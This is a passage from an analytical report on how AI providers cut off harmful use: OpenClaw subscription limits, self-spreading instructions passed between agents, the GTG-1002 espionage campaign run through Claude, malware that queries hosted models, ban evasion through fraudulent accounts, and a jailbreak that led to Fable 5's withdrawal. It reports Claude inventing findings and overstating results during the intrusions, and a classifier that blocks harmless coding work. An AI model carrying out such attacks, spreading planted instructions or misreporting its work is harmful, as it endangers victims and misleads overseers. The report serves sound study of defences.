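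Anthropic first acted against this on January 9. Its servers began rejecting subscription logins from third-party tools without warning, according to Garry's List (2026), a site that sharply criticised the move. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that some of those tools had been labelling their requests as coming from Claude Code. (A harness is the program around the model.) Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason for the block.

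In February, Anthropic confused its customers by adding wording to its documentation that barred subscription logins from any other product, including its own kit for building agents, the Agent SDK. Shihipar soon apologised for what he called a "docs clean up" and said that nothing was changing. The restrictive wording stayed, as AI Agents Gone Wild's *When documentation updates go wrong* noted.

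The change that mattered most to OpenClaw users took effect on Saturday, April 4, when Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering outside agent programs. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had announced it on X the day before. Users could keep Claude in OpenClaw but had to pay by the token, through the API or as extra usage on top of their plan. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Cherny as saying, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." He added that capacity was limited and that customers using Anthropic's own products and its API came first. In an email to customers, Anthropic blamed the tools' "outsized strain on our systems", as TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported.

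The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times for heavy users, enough to turn a $20 plan into a $1,000 bill. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* gives a first-hand account of an assistant that had run on one of the more expensive plans and now cost $25 to $50 a day, which it describes as unacceptable.

In May Anthropic announced that it would partly restore the use of outside agents on Claude subscriptions. From June 15, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, the Agent SDK and other automated use. The credit would expire each month, and Anthropic would deduct usage from it at full API prices, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to begin. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*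 (2026) said that nothing had changed and that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". That statement is hard to reconcile with the April rule, and it suggests that at least some outside programs could run on the flat fee again by June.

An October 7 update added monthly API credits to several plans, for use with an API key. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* prohibits developers from offering a Claude login inside their own products or routing their users' requests through subscriptions, and Anthropic may enforce this without notice. Subscribers may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even one that another company hosts.

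### Safety, cost or competition

Anthropic would have had safety reasons to restrict OpenClaw. Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" in such agents, which can read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages out. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the software only in an isolated environment and said he was scared even there. Yet neither Cherny's announcement nor the email gave safety as a reason, and the April rule did little to improve safety, because anyone who paid by the token could run the same agent with access to the same files.

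The changes had some side benefits for safety. A program that poses as Claude Code hides from Anthropic what kind of agent is sending the requests, and a program with an API key doesn't need to pose. The rule against collecting customers' logins also protects people from careless or dishonest developers. But Anthropic can know which program is calling and who pays for it without knowing whether the agent is harmful.

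There is much better evidence that cost was the reason. Many OpenClaw agents ran day and night on plans priced for people typing their own prompts. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* describes the subscription limits as heavily subsidised compared with API prices. At $25 a day, the Forrester writer's assistant would use $750 worth of tokens in a month, while the most expensive plan cost $200. API prices presumably exceed what it costs Anthropic to serve the tokens, so its loss on such a user would be smaller than the difference. Anthropic had tightened its limits at busy times before April. It also paused the credit plan in June, after obtaining more computing capacity in May. That timing fits the cost explanation, although Anthropic did not give that reason in its notice.

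Cost explains less well why the rule depended on whose program made the request. If tokens were the whole problem, Anthropic could have capped automated use equally in its own and other companies' programs. Instead, its subscriptions continued to cover Claude Code but stopped covering OpenCode, a fast-growing open-source rival, in January. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the April decision a betrayal of open-source developers. By May, OpenAI was courting Anthropic's heaviest users for its own coding agent, Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

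Still, Anthropic never stopped selling Claude for use in OpenClaw, as it probably would have if it had been determined to shut out its rivals. It can also design its own programs to reuse cached text, which would make the same work cheaper to serve. Garry's List says that Google introduced similar restrictions days after January's block, which could mean that both companies had the same cost problem or that both wanted to favour their own tools. Cost is the best explanation for the timing and size of the change, while competition helps to explain which tools Anthropic restricted.

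Over a weekend, one provider made thousands of agents more expensive to run, whatever its motive. It did not have to identify the harmful agents, and the owners of harmless assistants faced the higher costs too.

### Where the agents went

Steinberger shared workarounds after the April change, and Axios found that some users were exploring local models to avoid usage limits. Others paid or moved to cheaper hosted models. The best figures on the move to cheaper hosted models come from OpenRouter, which ranks the 20 models that OpenClaw agents use most through its service over 30 days. The shares below are sums calculated for this reference from OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) for May and from the November edition of the ranking.

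| Developer | Share of top-20 tokens, May 2026 | Share of top-20 tokens, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Google | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Z.ai | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Nvidia | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| StepFun | 5.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Others | 16.9% | 0.6% |

In May Anthropic still had the largest share of any developer. By November, token use for the Claude models in the top 20 fell from 1.8 trillion to 0.23 trillion, even though the total grew from 7.8 trillion to 11.4 trillion. Chinese developers' share rose from 48 to 92 percent over the same period, and StepFun's Step 5 Preview alone accounted for half of the tokens.

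The April rule was not the only cause. The trend towards Chinese models had started earlier, and they already held 61 percent of OpenRouter's overall traffic in February (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*). Prices must have mattered too. In November DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.006 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the agent in the earlier cost example would cost about nine cents a day to run on it. Some Claude users may also have gone back to their subscriptions after the June pause, and OpenRouter's figures would not include their requests, which would go straight to Anthropic.

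The shares also count tokens rather than agents, and an owner who pays almost nothing for tokens may let an agent use far more of them. The ranking leaves out local models because their requests don't pass through OpenRouter or any other provider, which also makes their use hard for anyone to count. Axios mentions users who were looking at local models but doesn't say how many. Many of the ranked models, including MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Kimi K3, have public weights, but the agents in this data used hosted copies that a company could cut off.

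Even with these gaps, the figures provide some evidence about switching, the least known and often the most important quantity in the first section's arithmetic. An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing one line of OpenClaw's settings, or let OpenRouter pick a model for each request. If Anthropic had refused to serve OpenClaw in May, the refusal would have affected at most 23 percent of the top-20 tokens, and customers could have switched to another model within minutes. In November it would have affected 2 percent.

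The network was no less dependent on hosted models overall. Half of the measured traffic now relied on a single model from StepFun, a larger share than all of Anthropic's models had held in May. That share was also unstable. A later page, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, shows Step 5 Preview with 3.03 trillion of 10.5 trillion tokens, or 29 percent. OpenRouter had also become a point of control over customers who reached all their models through one OpenRouter account. If it closed the account, they would lose every model at once, though they could still sign up directly with a developer.

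### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

The agents' shared channels also created a risk that does not depend on any owner's intentions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether harmful instructions could spread from one OpenClaw agent to the next, with each agent storing the instructions and passing them on. They ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network, and 63 percent succeeded. In longer tests, the instructions travelled through as many as five agents in a row. The instructions tended to die out because the models garbled the text when passing it on. Some models resisted much better than others, and a second agent program, Hermes Agent, was about as vulnerable as OpenClaw.

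The 63 percent figure is not an estimate of how many agents on the public internet would catch such an infection, because the researchers chose the messages and settings, and a real agent might never read a harmful message or might have an owner who notices. But they used unmodified OpenClaw with its default configuration, which is what many people run. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined had it switched on.

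A provider could have seen much of such an outbreak, because every hosted agent that reads an instruction sends it to a model. OpenClaw also puts its stored files into the prompt at the start of each session, so an infected agent would send the same text again each time. A provider that compared prompts across accounts might notice an unusual passage appearing in one account after another. This resembles the tracing method described earlier, except that here the attacker planted the text. Exact matching would miss copies that a model had reworded.

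Because users are spread over several companies, a provider can see both sides of only some exchanges between agents. If it serves a share s of the agents and messages pass between agents at random, it serves both the sender and the receiver for only s² of the messages. Anthropic's 23 percent from May, used here as a rough stand-in for its share of agents, gives about 5 percent, and StepFun's 51 percent from November gives about 26 percent. A routing service such as OpenRouter could see both sides whenever both agents used it, whichever models they had chosen, but only if it kept the content. Moltbook's operator would see every harmful post on the forum but none of the messages that agents exchanged on WhatsApp or Discord.

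Providers would also have to decide what to do with the infected agents they found. Most of the accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong and might not know that their assistant was infected. Cancelling their keys would stop the agents temporarily, because these instructions, unlike worms that carry their own model, do nothing without one. But the instructions would remain in files on the owners' machines and could start working again when the agents were connected to another model. Providers could instead block the harmful passage, warn the owner and leave the account open. The owner would still have to clean the files and switch on the sandbox, since the provider has no access to either.

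## Closing the accounts of spies, malware and propaganda networks

Most owners of agents on Moltbook had nothing to hide, but spies, extortionists and propagandists also use hosted models. A provider that finds them usually closes their accounts. Since 2025, providers and security companies have described several such cases. They have explained fairly well what a closure interrupts, but have reported much less about what the operators did next, which determines how many agents stay stopped.

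### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation on its service by a group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

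The campaign's operators connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools, most of them open source. Once a person had named a target, a coordinating instance of Claude divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to other instances. These jobs included scanning for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords, moving between the victim's machines and extracting data. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so screening requests one at a time could easily miss the attack. The operators' own software tracked the progress of each attack and combined the results.

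Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the use of stolen credentials. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

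Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, which at its peak reached thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began to build tools for earlier detection. It has not published the number of accounts or the campaign's start date, and without the start date outsiders cannot work out how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed. An account that Anthropic banned on the tenth day could have run 60 four-hour attack sequences during the investigation.

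The coordinator and the workers both depended on Claude, so closing the accounts would have stopped them. But the operators presumably kept their tools and the notes Claude had written, which listed the services it had found, the credentials it had stolen and the progress of each attack so that work could resume after an interruption. Another model could probably use the same notes. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' systems. A provider cannot remove a hidden account on a victim's server, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans.

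### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, cites unnamed researchers who urge caution because the case has had little independent validation. Their concern is justified, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the internet addresses, domain names or file fingerprints that other security teams could use to look for the same intruders. It also did not explain how it measured "tactical work", so nobody else can reproduce the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

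Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model appearing capable, and its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. But the company gained little by admitting that spies had used its product, possibly for weeks or months, or that Claude had invented results. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign took place and that Anthropic closed the accounts, but to treat the reported degree of autonomy as its own estimate.

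Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more cautious about who was responsible, calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". For several newer cases, it also lists domains and addresses that outsiders can check. The complaint has continued, however, and The National (2026) quotes an X user who responded to the newer report by accusing Anthropic of making claims that "cannot be verified".

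### Malware that asks a hosted model for instructions

In GTG-1002 the model ran the attack from outside the victim's network. Other attackers have put the call to the model inside the malware, so each infected computer contacts a provider. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found an example after receiving reports on July 10, 2025, of suspicious emails to government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the senders posed as ministry officials and attached malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA linked the attacks with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

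The malware LAMEHUG gets some of the commands it runs by prompting Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returns one-line Windows commands that collect system information and documents. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, LAMEHUG runs these commands and sends the results to the attackers' servers. It reaches the model through the API of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and sells access to hosted copies.

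LAMEHUG uses a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so the company can cut the malware off even though anyone can download the weights. Hugging Face would have to cancel every key in the malware, and security researchers at Cato Networks and SentinelLABS found well over 200. The infected computers would then receive no more commands from the model. The attackers could run Qwen on their own server, but they would have to send their victims a new version of the malware unless the old one could update itself. Putting the model inside the malware would be awkward because its 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each.

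Google found a similar dependence in PROMPTFLUX, one of the malware programs in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code every hour so that antivirus programs will not recognise it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its developers had written an API key into the program, according to HODL FM, which also reported that the malware was still in development and could not yet compromise a device. Google cut off the malware's access to Gemini and removed related assets, according to Particle.news' *Google Reports AI-Powered Malware in the Wild That Morphs Mid-Attack*.

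A key inside a program also makes it much easier to trace harmful activity to an account. Anyone who analyses a captured copy of PROMPTFLUX can find its key and report it to the provider, which can then cancel the key and look up the account's other requests.

Closing an account can disable malware only if the malware needs a hosted model while it runs. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to build malware and to rebuild it whenever a security product detected it. Closing that group's accounts would stop the rebuilding, or at least delay it until the group found another model, but copies already on victims' computers could keep working.

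There are also fewer cases than the names suggest, since ThreatCluster identifies PROMPTSTEAL, which Google's report describes, as another name for LAMEHUG. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* quotes Google calling this kind of malware "still nascent".

Criminals also sell chatbots for writing malware and fraudulent messages, often under the name WormGPT. Some are built on Grok, a hosted model from xAI. The researcher Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the standing instructions in these tools and revoke their API keys, but that this could become a "cat-and-mouse game". The original WormGPT used an open-source model, so there was no provider to close its account. It shut down after the journalist Brian Krebs exposed its creator, but new tools with the same name followed.

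### CopyCop's move to its own models

CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that publishes fake news websites. In May 2024, the security company Recorded Future described it as 12 websites that used a language model to rewrite real news outlets' articles with an anti-Western slant. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, noted soon afterwards that the sites seemed to be offline. By June, however, Recorded Future (2024) had found 120 new websites with more than 1,000 invented author profiles.

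Recorded Future says John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the websites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In 2024 Dougan said he owned some of the domains but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) counted more than 300 new websites in the CopyCop network that year. It also concluded that the network was very likely running its own copies of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, which other developers had altered to remove its restrictions. It listed this as a newly observed method and contrasted it with relying on Western AI companies.

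There is good evidence that Dougan used local models. He said so in an interview with French media, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Recorded Future also found a login page for a similar program on a website linked to him. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his servers. The evidence for exactly which model he used is weaker, because it relies partly on which altered versions of Llama were most popular and on a training cutoff date taken from a model's output, which is often wrong.

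There is less evidence about CopyCop's switch from hosted to local models. Recorded Future's comparison with Western services suggests that the network had used a hosted model before, but does not establish when it stopped or whether it stopped completely. The company also does not report that a provider had banned the network. The only motive on record comes from Dougan, who complained at a Moscow round table in January 2025 that Western models were biased and that there were no very good ones to "amplify Russian news". CopyCop is therefore evidence that a propaganda network can continue on local models, but not that a ban caused the switch. A provider's refusal to write propaganda could have had the same effect, but this is a guess.

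CopyCop's move to local models probably lowered the quality of its articles. Recorded Future argues that removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, and the articles contained stray model output, such as requests for clarification and descriptions of the rewriting. However, traces of generated text had also appeared in the network's headlines in 2024, so the local models may not have caused all the mistakes.

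The mistakes did not stop CopyCop from growing, perhaps because it needs little from its models. Much of what they do is rewrite news so that its sites look active. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. People prepare its most damaging material, including faked videos and interviews with false witnesses, and friendly influencers spread it. A small local model can do the rewriting, but an espionage group that wanted to replace Claude would need a much stronger one.

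### When banned users return

AI providers may have to ban the same users repeatedly. The best evidence comes from AI companies that collected Claude's answers in bulk and trained their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude and does not sell access to it in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller had managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

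By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies, including the three from February. The figures in Anthropic's later report cover different periods and overlap in purpose, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one group, plus a second group |
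| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group. DeepSeek's total number of exchanges was about 80 times the 150,000 that Anthropic had reported in February, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

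Faster bans raise an operator's costs even if they never close every account, because the operator has to replace accounts more often. By this reference's own calculation, an operator that needs N working accounts, each lasting L days on average, has to replace N / L accounts a day. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. To keep 3,500 working, it would need 350 new accounts a day if each lasted ten days, and 3,500 a day if each lasted one day.

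Anthropic has tried to make it harder for banned users to return. It now attributes suspicious accounts to an organisation where possible, so that it can act against them all together. It can require proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or connecting from unsupported countries, and bans those who don't provide it. It also blocks requests that its classifiers link to distillation, and shares technical details with other AI developers and cloud companies.

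These accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post used the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. The cases also differ from espionage because a company that wants to copy Claude has to return to Claude, while a spy or fraudster can use any model that is good enough. Zhipu, however, could use other models to collect examples of cyberattack skills. After Fable's safeguards weakened the results, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

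Smaller operators also return after their accounts are closed. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. It banned the accounts and said it expected him to try again. It also found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI warned it about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

### Weeks of access, hours to do damage

Attackers have kept access for weeks by using stolen API keys. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Break-ins can be much faster. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in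 hours. In another, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks can prevent later attacks, but the early victims have already lost their data.

| Case | Time before detection | What the provider cut off | What the operators did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown, no start date published | Claude accounts, over ten days | Unknown, though other teams may have kept access to victims |
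| LAMEHUG | Unknown | Not established | Not established |
| PROMPTFLUX | Unknown, but still in development when found | Access to Gemini | Not established |
| CopyCop | Unknown, first described in May 2024 | No ban reported | Added hundreds of websites and very likely used local models |
| French-speaking activist | About a month on stolen keys | Access to Claude | Not established |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Nearly 5,000 Claude accounts | Moved to a second group of accounts |

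Alibaba is the only operator in the table that a provider saw respond to a ban, and Anthropic saw it because Alibaba returned to the same service. If GTG-1002 had moved to a local model, its accounts would have become inactive, just as if it had given up. Providers' reports therefore cannot show f, the share of agents that continue on another model. Researchers learned about CopyCop's local models because its websites were public and Dougan talked about his work.

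### Cases that nobody detected

The published cases include only operators who were caught, and providers choose which of those to describe. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It also studied a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how they coordinate their agents. That may be true of the accounts it caught, but skilled operators may be better at avoiding notice, in which case the data would contain too few of them.

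Outsiders sometimes find operations that a provider has missed. Anthropic's 2026 report describes how the company discovered nine propaganda operations. It found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through outside tips. One tip was OpenAI's warning about the Kenyan operation, and the other came from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group and had noticed a radio station in the Central African Republic.

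Providers could use such outside discoveries to estimate how many operations they miss. Suppose a provider finds 60 operations on its service and independent investigators find 40, including 20 that the provider also found. The provider has then caught half of the investigators' cases. If it catches half of all cases, there are about 120 in total and it has missed about 60. The true numbers would probably be higher, because careless operators are easier for both groups to find.

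## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Unlike with the account closures in the previous section, nobody had to identify a harmful user first. The episode shows how fast a provider can act when it doesn't have to tell its users apart, and how easily those users switch to alternatives.

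### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. NDTV reports that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, but neither of Anthropic's posts gives that figure. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.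 Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what the company described to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, trained to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Most paid plans included Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly usage limits until July 7, after which subscribers had to buy usage credits to use it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards,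 faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals.

### The legal authority and the disputed reason

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export without going through public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department notify a company of a licence requirement.

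Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second provision an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, such as Russia and China. The letter, however, covered foreigners from all countries and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A larger doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. Export rules normally apply when a company hands over the technology itself, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The department could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay points out that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct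 the original code from it.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But this theory fits a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

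The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the concern came from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the researchers had asked the model to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

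If those tests are right, the order removed very little dangerous ability from the market, because the other models stayed on sale. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government's letter contains no technical detail, so Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's.

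### Why an order about some users removed the model for all

Under export rules, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident is foreign, as is any company not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their nationality, so it can't distinguish a French engineer working in Texas from an American one. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* says that blocking by geography is technically simpler than blocking by nationality. But a geographic block would not have satisfied this order, which also applied to foreigners living in the United States.

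The problem was harder with business customers, because an American company may have one account but employ people of many nationalities, and its agents may pass along requests from any of them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned firms that the restriction could apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the models. Anthropic would have needed to know which person each request came from, and even a verified company account does not show that.

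Providers can cut off access at several levels, and the less they know about the target, the more bystanders they affect.

| What the provider revokes | What it has to know | Who else loses access | What the target can try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One API key | Which key sent the harmful requests | Other programs that share the key | Another key |
| An account | Which customer is responsible | The customer's other teams, and all users of any product built on the account | A new account or a reseller |
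| A region | Where the requests come from | Everyone else in the region | A connection through another country |
| A whole model | Nothing about its users | Every other user of the model | A different model |

An order based on nationality doesn't match any of these levels. Anthropic had to withdraw the whole model because no narrower level was certain to include everyone the order covered. Partly restoring Mythos 5 two weeks later was easier because the government had approved specific organisations, and Anthropic only had to give those organisations access again.

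Removing a whole model also cuts off accounts that the provider hasn't identified, which account bans can't do. In the first section's survival formula, removal raises d, the share of agents on the service that the provider cuts off, to 1 for that model. Anthropic spent ten days finding and closing the accounts in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but needed only hours to stop everyone from using Fable 5. Most of the difference is probably the time needed to work out which accounts belong to whom.

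### What happened to agents that used Fable 5

Some automated services failed at first because they still requested the withdrawn model. At GitLab, which sells a software development platform, everyone who selected Fable 5 in the agent chat received an error. GitLab's incident report *Duo* (2026) records sustained errors on its agent platform until engineers removed the model from the service. Users then had to select another model by hand.

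Netlify, which hosts websites, had the same problem in its service for passing requests to AI models. It posted a notice about 11 hours after the order, reproduced in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Vercel, which runs a similar service, suspended Fable 5 for all its users but told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that they could still use Anthropic's other models. None of the three companies reported how many tasks had failed.

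An operator can prevent most such failures by listing a second model for the program to call when the first does not answer. When Fable 5 returned, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) recommended this kind of fallback to Vercel's customers for requests that the new classifier blocked. The same setting would also help an agent keep running if its model were withdrawn.

The best usage data come from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a study of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests, and somebody then decides whether to merge each one. Claude Code can add a line crediting the model it used. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

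| Period in 2026 | Share of Claude-credited pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests per developer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | None | 4.8 |
| June 9 to 12, Fable 5 available | 82.3% | Not given |
| During the suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| July 2 to 15, after the return | 26.9% | 5.2 |

The developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day of the order, and during the suspension 74.6 percent of their Claude-credited pull requests named Opus 4.8. Their work did not slow down, as measured in the last column, which includes work done without Claude and so still counts developers who moved to a rival's model. For this group, the share of agents that continued on another model (f in the formula) looks close to 1.

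Losing Fable 5 also had little visible effect on whether the work succeeded. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Yet Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a common test of coding ability.

Merging is a weak measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. The developers were already getting more than 90 percent of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 arrived, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Hua's data show that work continued, but not that it was equally good.

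The suspension was also an easy test of whether users could switch models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few people could have built much around it. The replacement came from the same company and worked in the same program with the same account. A ban on all of Anthropic's models would have forced people to find another provider, and a ban on every leading American model would have left them with weaker or foreign ones. The developers in Hua's study could choose another model, but an unattended agent with no fallback might have stopped until its owner noticed.

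There is much less evidence about moves to other companies' models. Hua's shares for each model cover only pull requests that credit Claude, so they would not show a move to GPT or to an open-weight model. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, had been the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since the news broke, but Kilo sells access to such models and gives no earlier ranking for comparison. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter does not settle the question either, because Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the surge from March, three months before the order.

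Few of the developers went straight back to Fable 5, but this doesn't show that they had stopped trusting Anthropic, because Fable 5 was also expensive, had moved to usage credits partway through Hua's last period, and had a new classifier that blocked more ordinary coding work. Billing data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards, are consistent with price being a reason. Willison reports from those data that Opus 4.8 received 28 percent of customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July, and Tunguz puts Fable 5's share at 11 percent a month after launch.

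### A cut-off with eleven weeks' notice

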